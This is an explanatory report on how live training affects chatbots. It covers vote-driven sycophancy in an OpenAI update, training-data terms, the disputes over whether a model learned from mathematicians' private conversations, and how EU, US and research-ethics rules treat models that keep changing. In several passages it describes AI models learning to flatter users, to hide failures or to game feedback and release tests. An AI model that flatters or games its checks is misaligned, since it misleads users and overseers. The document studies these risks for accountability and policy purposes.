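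All three explanations could be true. Votes may have rewarded flattery, the weight given to them may have let that reward prevail over others, and a sycophancy test might have stopped the release. OpenAI has admitted that releasing the update was a mistake, but the public record doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the votes. OpenAI has published no experiment that isolates their effect. It could repeat the training without the vote-based reward, keep everything else the same, and compare how sycophantic the two versions are. Since the three changes OpenAI named may have affected one another, testing every combination of them would take eight versions. Some of the missing evidence may be in the company's files. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed its records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

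## User data terms and the Navier–Stokes dispute: tracing what a model learned from whom

In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about how fluids move. Two mathematicians had been drafting closely related work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and one asked whether the model had learned from their drafts. No public evidence shows that it had. But people outside OpenAI can't check, and the company at first said it couldn't rule out an indirect contribution.

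### What the companies' terms allow

Whether a company may train on a conversation depends mainly on the type of account. Personal ChatGPT accounts allow training by default, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October of that year to choose whether to allow it. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) extended training to personal Copilot accounts from 24 April, unless users opt out. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* ties training to a setting called Keep Activity. Meta trains on conversations with its chatbot and extended this to the EU, as announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025).

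| Company | Training on personal accounts | Exempt customers or data | Retention | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare; API | Deleted chats go within 30 days, with exceptions | Authorised staff and contractors may read chats to improve models, unless the user opts out |
| Anthropic | The user must choose | Claude for Work, Government and Education; API | Up to 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Safety review of flagged chats |
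| GitHub | Yes, unless the user opts out | Copilot Business and Enterprise; repositories owned by enterprises | Announcement gives no period | Announcement doesn't mention it |
| Google | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | Business, education and public-sector Workspace customers | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for reviewed chats | Trained reviewers read some chats and suggest better answers |
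| Meta | Yes; people in the EU may object | Private messages, unless someone in the chat shares them with Meta's AI | Deleted chats stay out of future training | Trained reviewers may process voice recordings from Quest headsets |

The Meta row is the least certain. Its rule on deleted chats comes from Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024), which also reported that Meta let people opt out only in Brazil and Europe.

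GitHub collects a wide range of data through its coding assistant, Copilot. It may train on the suggestions people accept or modify, the code around the cursor, file names, how people move between files, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It doesn't collect the code stored in private repositories, but it may use whatever Copilot processes while someone works on that code. The company had already trained on data from Microsoft employees for about a year, and says this increased acceptance rates in several programming languages.

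Rating an answer can override a user's decision to opt out of training. After a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user had turned training off. A Gemini user who has turned off Keep Activity and then sends feedback also gives Google the last 24 hours of their chats. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. Google promises Workspace customers, however, that it won't use feedback to train the generative models behind the service.

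Other exceptions are easier to overlook. Codex has a separate setting for training on a user's full coding environment, and turning off training in ChatGPT doesn't change it. OpenAI may also train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, even if the user has turned off training in their general settings.

A company can also get a person's information from someone else. Naidu (2025) explains in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that, under Facebook's December 2025 policy, the company records what other people tell its AI about a user, including messages the user sent them. The user's own settings can't prevent a friend from pasting a private message into the chat.

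### Why opting out does not undo past training

Opting out stops some future uses of a person's data but leaves existing models unchanged. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the weights $\theta$ according to

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla \ell(z_t;\theta_t),$$

where $z_t$ is the training example at step $t$, $\ell$ is the loss on that example and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If $z_t$ is a user's conversation, it changes $\theta_{t+1}$, and the next step starts from those changed weights. Every later step therefore depends slightly on the conversation. Subtracting the original change at the end would not remove these later effects. To be sure of removing them all, a company would have to go back to a checkpoint from before the conversation and repeat the rest of the training without it.

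Anthropic and OpenAI don't promise to remove a user's data from trained models after the user opts out. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* states that the data will stay in finished models and in training that has already started. Anthropic does promise to leave previously stored chats out of future training runs. OpenAI promises only to exclude new conversations, and doesn't say what happens to older ones.

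Deleting a conversation doesn't always remove it from the company's systems, too. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but not if it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes their activity, because it has disconnected those chats from the account. Its Keep Activity setting also doesn't control whether Google uses chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

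### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid of constant density are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\,\Delta u+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0.$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity (internal friction) and $f$ an outside force. The problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit within a finite time. The Euler equations are the simpler case without friction, where $\nu=0$.

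Most mathematicians leave out the force $f$ when they discuss the Navier–Stokes problem, although the official version includes it. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised that a carefully chosen force might cause a blow-up. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, pursued this approach for about a year using language models, including those in Codex. On 15 August 2026 they obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations with a force.

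According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began working on the problem on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. It gave these problems to groups of AI agents running on a new internal model. On 5 September, a group of about 10,000 agents found a blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force, which resolves the problem as officially stated.

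Before either side published, Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes his statement, in which he says OpenAI told him that the model hadn't looked up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. He added that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and wasn't accusing anyone.

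An agent that searched stored conversations while working on the proof could have copied a particular step, and the agents' logs should show the search. But a model trained on the drafts months earlier might solve the problem more easily without any agent opening a file.

On 8 September, OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that no one had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said a contribution through training was unlikely, but that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had improved its models. The next evening, it told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

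The two statements are compatible because the second covers only one person's use of one product over two months, whereas the first covers both mathematicians' use of any OpenAI product over any period. Those two months include the August breakthrough, so the denial covers the drafts most likely to have helped, but not Buckmaster's earlier prompts or any of Alpöge's. In the quoted statement, OpenAI doesn't explain why it is certain. The model's training data may have included no user conversations from after a certain date, which would explain why the company could be sure about recent prompts and not older ones.

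### What the proofs reveal

OpenAI's strongest public argument is that the proofs differ. For the Euler equations, Buckmaster and Alpöge's blow-up requires a force, while OpenAI's agents found one without it. The agents then proved a blow-up for the full Navier–Stokes equations, a result the pair had not published. Sam Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

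OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a force, the little-explored route that Buckmaster and Alpöge had chosen. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI focused on this route after learning of their work. OpenAI says that it assigned separate groups of agents to all four versions of the official problem, two of which allow a force. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work was public. The agents could therefore have become interested in forcing without access to anyone's private drafts.

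Different proofs are good evidence that the agents didn't simply copy an argument. They are weaker evidence that training didn't help in a more general way, such as by making the agents better at the techniques both projects needed. Similar proofs wouldn't have settled the matter either, because both sides could have learned the same method from published papers.

The rumour that a solution existed may have helped OpenAI more than any training data did. Willison (2026) suggests in his blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that knowing an unpublished solution exists could lead a company to spend millions of dollars trying to publish one first. He estimates that the tokens used across all the problems would have cost $15 million at OpenAI's public price for GPT-6 Astra. A promise never to train on customers' conversations would not stop a company from acting on such a rumour.

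TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown denied that anyone had read the mathematicians' prompts. He also said that the model had no live web access and ran on computers with extra security. His colleague Sébastien Bubeck, who took part in the calls with Buckmaster, said that OpenAI's team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. The two sides also disagree about whether Bubeck tried to exclude Alpöge from authorship, but neither account of that conversation is relevant to what the model was trained on.

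### Andreas Thom's complaint

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, had raised a similar question a few weeks earlier. On 1 August, OpenAI announced that Astra had settled ten open problems, and the results included the first known non-sofic group, a kind of algebraic structure whose existence had been in doubt for 27 years. Thom and a colleague had spent months discussing related mathematics with ChatGPT, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026). Thom asked OpenAI whether those conversations had entered its training data, and whether Astra could read them while working on the proof.

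Mark Sellke, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom later argued that the reply addressed only direct access. He called it unjustifiably broad and, in hindsight, dishonest. He has not claimed to have proof that OpenAI used his conversations, but he has asked the company to disclose the basis for its denial. OpenAI had not publicly responded to his posts by 10 September.

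Thom had turned off training on 29 June. Under OpenAI's terms, that kept his later conversations out of training, but not necessarily the earlier ones. He was surprised that Astra had followed an approach like his, since most researchers favoured another. But the decisive step built on methods Thom had already published with Gábor Kun, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*. Astra could have learned the approach from those publications.

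Such overlaps will become common even if companies never train on private drafts. Suppose mathematicians have discussed each of ten well-known problems with ChatGPT, and a model then solves all ten. Some of those mathematicians will have tried a method similar to the model's. This overlap is evidence that the model was trained on their conversations only if it would be much less likely without that training. An unpublished error or an arbitrary choice of notation that reappeared in the model's proof would be stronger evidence than a shared method.

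### Why the data are hard to trace

De-identification removes information that links data to a person. For instance, according to *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic separates conversations from the user's ID before using them, and filters or obscures sensitive data. This protects people if someone later reads the data, but it also means a company may be unable to answer "Did you train on my conversations?" by looking up the person's account.

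Removing Thom's name from a conversation wouldn't remove his mathematical ideas. With his permission, OpenAI could search its training data for distinctive passages from his chats. A match would show that the text was in the data, but not that it affected Astra's proof. If the search found nothing, how to interpret that would depend on what form the data had taken.

A company can train a model on what it learns from a conversation without keeping the text, for example by having another model rewrite the conversation as a practice problem. Suppose a mathematician asks for help with a lemma, and the company turns the lemma into an exercise with different notation. A model trained on the exercise still learns from the mathematician's draft, even though the draft isn't in its training data. Searching that data for the original wording would miss the connection.

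Conversations can also reach a model through an earlier model. A company may start training from an old checkpoint, or use an older model to write examples for a new one. If the older model had trained on a draft, the draft could affect the new model even though it isn't in the new training data. OpenAI's internal model was still training during the Navier–Stokes effort, and the company gave its agents a newer version partway through. A complete answer would have to cover every version the agents used, along with the models and data that went into them.

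### Measuring the influence of one conversation

The most direct test is to train two models, one with the conversation and one without it, and compare them. If $S(D)$ is the chance that a model trained on data $D$ solves the problem, the influence of a conversation $z$ is

$$S(D)-S(D\setminus\{z\}),$$

where $D\setminus\{z\}$ means the same data with $z$ removed. Training a frontier model a second time would be extremely expensive, and even two full runs might not be enough.

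Suppose the model trained without the conversation solves the problem in 29% of attempts, and the model trained with it solves the problem in 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the company would need about 33,000 attempts with each model. One successful attempt at Navier–Stokes took thousands of agents several days. If the conversation raised the success rate from 5% to 50%, about 20 attempts with each model would be enough. But two training runs can also differ by chance, so the company would have to repeat the training several times to be sure of the cause.

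Data attribution is research that tries to estimate these effects without retraining. One standard method, influence functions, estimates how much removing an example $z$ would increase the model's loss on an answer $q$:

$$\Delta\ell(q)\approx\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla\ell(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z).$$

$N$ is the number of training examples. The gradients $\nabla\ell(z)$ and $\nabla\ell(q)$ show how small changes to the weights would affect the loss on the conversation and on the answer. $H$ describes the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. A positive result means the conversation made the answer more likely.

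For a model with 8 billion weights, $H$ would have $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss on one fixed dataset, but a chatbot goes through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, each with its own data and objective. The formula measures the probability of a particular text, which is different from a model's ability to discover a proof. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes, and most of those tokens are not in the final proof.

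Influence functions are therefore better suited to ranking possible sources of an answer than to proving which ones affected it. A company could use them to find the thousand conversations that seem to have contributed most to an answer and then examine those. A low score for Buckmaster's drafts wouldn't prove that they had no effect, since the approximation might be wrong or the influence might have come through an earlier model.

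Outsiders usually have neither a model's weights nor its training data, so they test what the model can recognise or repeat. Dataconomy reports that researchers found GPT-4o recognised much more text from paywalled O'Reilly books than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But the researchers acknowledged that OpenAI might have got the excerpts from users who had pasted them into ChatGPT. Even when a test correctly shows that a model has seen a text, it may not show where the text came from.

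Repetition is easier to demonstrate. In 2025, a German court ruled against OpenAI in a case about the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The rights organisation GEMA argued that ChatGPT could produce recognisable sections of them in response to simple requests (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2025). Famous lyrics appear on many web pages, so a model has many chances to memorise them. A private draft may appear only once, and a model can use a mathematical idea from it without repeating any of its sentences.

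### What could settle such a dispute

The simplest useful record is a cut-off date. If OpenAI could show that no user data from after 1 January had entered the model, directly or through an earlier model, it could rule out every later conversation without identifying any user. For older conversations, investigators would need the facts TNW lists: which products and plans the mathematicians used, and whether those allowed training at the time. A conversation on an exempt plan should not have entered the training data unless the customer had chosen to share it.

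The company would also need a provenance record for each checkpoint, listing the datasets, reward models and earlier checkpoints used to build it, with dates and a description of any rewriting or filtering. An independent auditor could then search the relevant data with the mathematicians' permission, without publishing other people's conversations. The agents' logs, which TNW also mentions, could show whether an agent had opened private drafts, but not whether the model had trained on them.

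A company could make later searches easier by calculating a short digital fingerprint from the text of each conversation that enters the training data and storing it without the user's name. The user could calculate the same fingerprint from a saved copy and ask an auditor to look for it. Changing even one character changes an ordinary fingerprint, so the company would have to calculate it before removing personal details and keep a record of what it later made from the text. Linking training data more closely to its sources would also help the company find and remove dishonest votes, but it would make de-identification less complete.

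Users could test whether the company follows its terms, without its cooperation, by planting invented facts. For example, a group of testers could write 1,000 statements about imaginary places, choose one at random, and mention it in conversations on accounts that allow training. They would later ask a new model which of the 1,000 seemed most familiar. A model that had not learned from the conversations would pick the planted statement by chance only one time in 1,000. The testers could plant another statement on accounts that had opted out, to check whether opting out works.

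A positive result would be strong evidence because the testers chose the planted statement at random. A negative result would be much less informative, since the company might have filtered out the statement or the model might not have memorized it. The test also can't resolve the existing disputes, because nobody wrote 999 equally plausible versions of Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts and kept them from OpenAI. Without those versions, there is no comparable baseline for how familiar the real drafts should seem by chance.

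Courts can sometimes obtain records that users can't. In a copyright case brought by news organisations, a New York court ordered OpenAI to hand over about 20 million anonymised chat logs, Notebookcheck reports. The organisations want to use the logs to show that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. A court could also use chat logs to confirm what a mathematician had typed, but it would need training records to find out whether OpenAI had used it in training.

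## Laws and research ethics: rules written for a finished model and a separate experiment

Good training records could show what went into each version of a model, but someone still has to decide when a changed model needs a new safety check. Most safety laws are written for a model that a company finishes, tests and then releases. Rules on research with people are similarly written for experiments that are separate from ordinary service. In a live training loop, the model keeps changing after it is tested, and every user's conversation can also be used as data.

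### What a test of one version says about the next

Suppose an outside laboratory takes two weeks to evaluate a coding assistant. At one checkpoint every five hours, the fastest rate Cursor has reported, the number of new versions released in the meantime is

$$\frac{14\times24}{5}\approx67.$$

Some of the laboratory's findings will probably still hold. If the assistant couldn't help anyone build a biological weapon, two weeks of feedback on code edits is unlikely to have taught it how. Findings about what the model tends to do, such as how often it flatters people or hides a failure, are less likely to hold, because feedback acts directly on those tendencies.

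A slow decline is also hard to see from one version to the next. Suppose a chatbot encourages harmful behaviour in 2% of risky conversations, and each update adds 0.1 percentage points. After 67 updates the rate is 8.7%. The company would need about 315,000 test conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a single update at the 5% significance level. It would need only about 170 with each to detect the difference between the newest version and the one the laboratory tested. A company should therefore compare each new version with a fixed reference version as well as with the previous one.

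### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act addresses this problem directly, but mainly for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and medical devices. Its *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which it calls feedback loops. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes these loops as one cause of distribution shift, a change in the data a model encounters. Research on performative prediction also studies this shift. It is less clear whether flattery that accustoms users to more flattery would count as biased output.

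Article 15 also requires protection against data poisoning, but it refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties". A customer who votes dishonestly from an ordinary account is authorised to vote, so it is arguable whether the article covers feedback poisoning.

Before release, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", defined as a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start.

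A company could therefore retrain a hiring system every day without a new assessment if its original documents described the expected changes. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Schnurr also points out that providers can choose how broadly to write that assessment, and that broad wording means fewer later changes need review. The paper was written for the think tank CERRE, in a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

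The paper gives the example of an employer that regularly retrains a recruitment tool on the latest twelve months of applications. The tool may become less accurate for some demographic groups, even though the kind of data has not changed. In another example, a hospital's surgical risk score gets an approved update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A separate alarm system uses the score to decide how closely to monitor patients after surgery, and it may now work less well even though nobody has changed it.

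Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these rules will start to apply on 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Their providers will have to decide whether months of retraining count as such a change.

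An ordinary chatbot or coding assistant is not a high-risk system. But a company that builds a tool on a chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr finds the law less clear when a personnel department merely uses a general assistant to compare candidates.

The Act's ban on certain manipulative practices, in force since February 2025, applies to ordinary chatbots. It covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, as well as the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation. According to the Act's recitals, the provider need not have intended the harm. That matters for feedback gaming because a model can learn it by trial and error, without the provider intending it. A regulator would still have to find the behaviour and link it to the harm.

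### How the EU treats the models behind chatbots

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), these rules are already in force and the accompanying code of practice is voluntary. Companies can follow the code to help show that they comply. The code's safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. The chapter is aimed mainly at the models behind the largest chatbots, so a small company's coding assistant may not be covered, especially if the company has only lightly modified someone else's model.

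Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), each developer sends the EU's AI Office a report that explains why a model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update this report if that explanation no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities or propensities. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model. With some exceptions, it must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, a period in which Cursor's fastest schedule would produce about 870 checkpoints.

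The developer makes the initial judgement about whether any of those checkpoints needs a full assessment, which depends on the meaning of "materially". The code also requires lighter tests at trigger points, which the developer can define by time or by the amount of training. These tests suit live training better, since a company could run them after every hundred updates without deciding whether any single update was material.

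The code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that every covered developer must assess, but describes it as manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A chatbot that learned to encourage relapse in a scattered 2% of its users might not fit that description, even though 2% of a popular product's users can be millions of people.

### Approving changes in advance: the FDA's approach

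The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed approach to planned changes. Makers of medical devices normally have to submit a new application before making a significant change. A predetermined change control plan lets the agency authorise specified changes as part of the original application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled device* (2024) explains. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

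According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make, an explanation of how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and an assessment of their effects. For example, the maker of a program that detects skin cancer might plan to retrain it on new photographs every three months. It could promise to release an update only if the program still found at least 95% of cancers in a fixed set of test images, and at least 92% in every group of patients. A new version that met these conditions would not need a new application, but one that also diagnosed eczema would.

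Here the regulator approves a process for changing the software and limits on the result, so it doesn't matter much how many versions the process produces each year. The approach works for a cancer detector because the detector has one job and biopsies can show whether it was right. Cursor could write a fairly precise plan for Tab, which also has a narrow job. A plan for ChatGPT would need limits for everything people ask it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before April 2025, so a plan written before that would probably have left sycophancy out.

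FDA plans cover only software that counts as a medical device. A general chatbot doesn't become a medical device just because people ask it about their symptoms, and a coding assistant is even further from what the FDA regulates.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a model can pass that threshold while people are using it. For example, a model that starts at $9\times10^{25}$ operations and adds $10^{22}$ with each checkpoint, at one checkpoint every five hours, would reach the threshold after 1,000 checkpoints, or about seven months.

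A developer of such a model must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define how much change is substantial, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. A company could set a sensible limit on total change since the last report, or a vague one that no single checkpoint would exceed.

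The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It may cover the chatbots with the most users, but the risk assessments therefore needn't examine whether those chatbots flatter people or give bad advice about medication.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. New York revised the act to follow California's law closely, so, like that law, it doesn't define how many small updates make a substantial modification.

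A separate California law covers many more products. Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) notes that developers of generative AI services must publish documentation about their training data with each release or substantial modification. Retraining counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes how the service works or performs. The law requires only a general description of the data, which wouldn't tell a user whether their own conversations were included.

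| Rules | Ordinary chatbot or coding assistant | What a change to the model requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Outside, unless adapted for a high-risk use | New assessment if the change is substantial and unplanned |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk (in force) | The underlying model, if powerful enough | New risk assessment if the change is material, under the voluntary code |
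| FDA change plans (in use) | Outside | No new application if the change follows the approved plan |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | The underlying model, if powerful enough | New public report if the change is substantial |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The underlying model, if powerful enough and the developer large enough | Follows California's approach |

### When serving users becomes research

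American research ethics usually starts from the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979 after scandals in medical research. The report defines practice as what a professional does solely to benefit a particular patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success, and research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalisable knowledge. A doctor who tries an unusual treatment to help one patient is not necessarily doing research, but the report recommends reviewing any activity that contains an element of research, to protect the people involved.

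Live training combines the two purposes in a single conversation. A chatbot's reply is meant to help the user, and the user's reaction helps train the next version. The purposes conflict when a company deliberately varies replies to find out what works, because sending a user something other than the reply the model scores highest for them mainly benefits future users. The Belmont Report's definition of research, however, refers to knowledge that people express in theories and principles. A company that changes a model's weights may learn nothing it could write down, so the update may not be research by that definition, even if users bear risks similar to those of research subjects.

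The main US regulation based on the report is the Common Rule. It requires review by an ethics board and, in most cases, informed consent for research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. Many universities extend similar protections to all their research. A company that uses its own money to test its own chatbot is generally outside the rule, though Maryland law extends the federal standards to all research on people in the state.

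The definition of research also gives companies an incentive not to publish their tests. A company that compares two chatbots only to choose one isn't trying to produce generalisable knowledge. If it publishes the comparison, as Meta did with its hearts, the same test looks much more like research, so the companies that tell the public most can attract the most criticism.

The EU's AI Act similarly exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr explains that companies can test high-risk systems outside the laboratory if they register the test, follow a plan and get participants' informed consent. The Act has no equivalent procedure for general-purpose models or ordinary chatbots. Schnurr considers it unclear whether an A/B test inside an existing product counts as research on the new version or as a release of it. California's law has a similar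 gap, because giving a model to outsiders primarily to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment.

### The Facebook experiment

The best-known dispute over this boundary concerns an experiment that Adam Kramer of Facebook ran with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who were then at Cornell University. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. In one group, each post containing a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out each time the user loaded the feed. In another group, Facebook did the same with posts containing a negative word. For control groups, it left out a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in people's own posts.

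For people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in what they wrote was about 0.1 percentage points lower, and the share of negative words was 0.04 points higher. For those who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words was 0.07 points lower, and the share of positive words was 0.06 points higher. Participants wrote about 180 words each on average, so the largest effect was roughly one fewer positive word for every five or six people. That effect was tiny, at 0.02 standard deviations.

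A tiny average effect doesn't prove that nobody was badly affected. The average would also be 0.02 if 2% of people shifted by a full standard deviation and everyone else didn't change. The method was also weak because software that counts words can mistake "not happy" for a positive message, and people don't always write what they feel.

When the study appeared in 2014, most of the anger was about consent. The researchers wrote that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy, but journalists found that the policy hadn't mentioned research until four months after the experiment. Cornell's ethics board had decided it didn't need to review the project because Facebook had conducted the experiment and Cornell's researchers worked only with the results. The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, later published an expression of concern that the experiment might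 not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out, though it acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule. Kramer apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused, which he said its benefits might not have justified.

### The defence of A/B testing

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended experiments of this kind. Facebook's algorithm was already choosing posts for everyone, and nobody knew how those choices affected people's moods. Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for cases where people object to an experiment comparing two policies but would accept either policy if a company imposed it on everyone without a test. In 2019, she and her colleagues reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants, many of whom objected in this way to experiments in areas such as medicine and education.

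If a company with 500 million users tries a new chatbot on 1% of them, 5 million people are exposed to any fault. Releasing it to everyone without a test would expose all 500 million and leave no comparison group to reveal the harm. This is a strong argument against banning A/B tests or making them much harder than releasing a product.

The defence is weaker when the company measures only what it hopes to improve. OpenAI's test of its flattering GPT-4o update protected few people because it measured approval and use. The defence also depends on the company having no good reason to think one version is worse, but some of OpenAI's testers already had doubts. Finally, the defence justifies comparisons, and a live training loop doesn't always include one. If every user gets each new checkpoint, there is no comparison group.

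Asking users for consent before every update would be pointless if updates came every five hours, since people would click through the request. A company could instead ask users once whether they want to receive early versions, tell them what kinds of behaviour it varies, and let them opt out later without losing the product. OpenAI promised an opt-in testing phase for some updates after April 2025. But volunteers are probably more enthusiastic and technically skilled than other users, so a version that works for them still needs a randomised test on a broader group.

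### Possible controls on continuous updates

Companies already run fixed tests on their checkpoints. Cursor does so before each release of Composer, and Microsoft built its 19 regression tests for Copilot from past failures. These tests are easy to repeat, but rejecting every checkpoint that fails one would also block some good ones. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a single test would wrongly reject about three of 67 harmless checkpoints. If engineers keep adjusting the reward until the model passes, they may also teach it the test. An outside evaluator could make this harder by keeping some of the questions secret.

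Schnurr suggests a periodic check on whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, but regulators haven't adopted this. Developers could also limit the statistical distance between the current model and the last one that had a full assessment. A standard result guarantees that

$$|p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{tested}}|\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D},$$

where $p$ is how often a version gives some kind of harmful response and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently the two versions distribute probability over whole responses. If $D$ is 0.0002, the rate can't have changed by more than one percentage point. If $D$ reaches 2, the formula guarantees nothing, and reinforcement learning can easily move a chatbot that far. The guarantee also applies only to the mix of conversations in which the company measured $D$, so it could miss a large change for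 a small group.

Many training methods already penalise a model for moving away from a reference model. But if the company running a live training loop replaces that reference with the latest checkpoint after every update, the penalty limits the change in each update but not the total change across updates.

Holding back a group of users can reveal effects that no test of the model would find. *Focusing on the Long-term*, a 2015 paper by Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang, describes how Google kept groups of users on different advertising policies for long periods, then showed them all the same ads. Differences in how often they clicked revealed what each group had learned from its earlier experience. Partly because of this work, Google halved the number of ads in its mobile search results. The same design could show whether using a flattering chatbot for months changes how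 people judge its answers. But the held-back users would miss real improvements, and the company would still have to give them urgent safety fixes. The published accounts of live training at Meta and Cursor describe no group held back for months.

A log of reward changes would take less work. Each entry could record the old and new formulas, the reason for the change and the first checkpoint it affected. If people suddenly kept more of Composer's edits, the log would help engineers tell whether users had changed or the company had changed what it rewarded. Jackson and colleagues described two reward corrections after the fact, which is useful but isn't a running record. The EU's code requires a dated changelog for updates to a model's safety report, but doesn't specifically require one for reward changes. Companies may consider the formulas trade secrets, in which case they could show the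 log only to an auditor.

Most outside audits examine a particular version of a model. Under the EU's code, developers should include reports from independent evaluators or explain why they used none, and California requires large developers to disclose how far third parties were involved. An audit of a live training loop would also have to examine how the company turns behaviour into rewards, which tests can stop a release, and how quickly the company can return to an earlier version. The FDA's review of change plans is the closest working example. Cursor's and Meta's reports on their training mention no outside audit of this kind.

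An auditor could also choose past checkpoints at random and test them, if the company had kept them. For a model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each, 67 checkpoints would take up about 134 terabytes, which would be a small expense for a company that can afford to train such a model.
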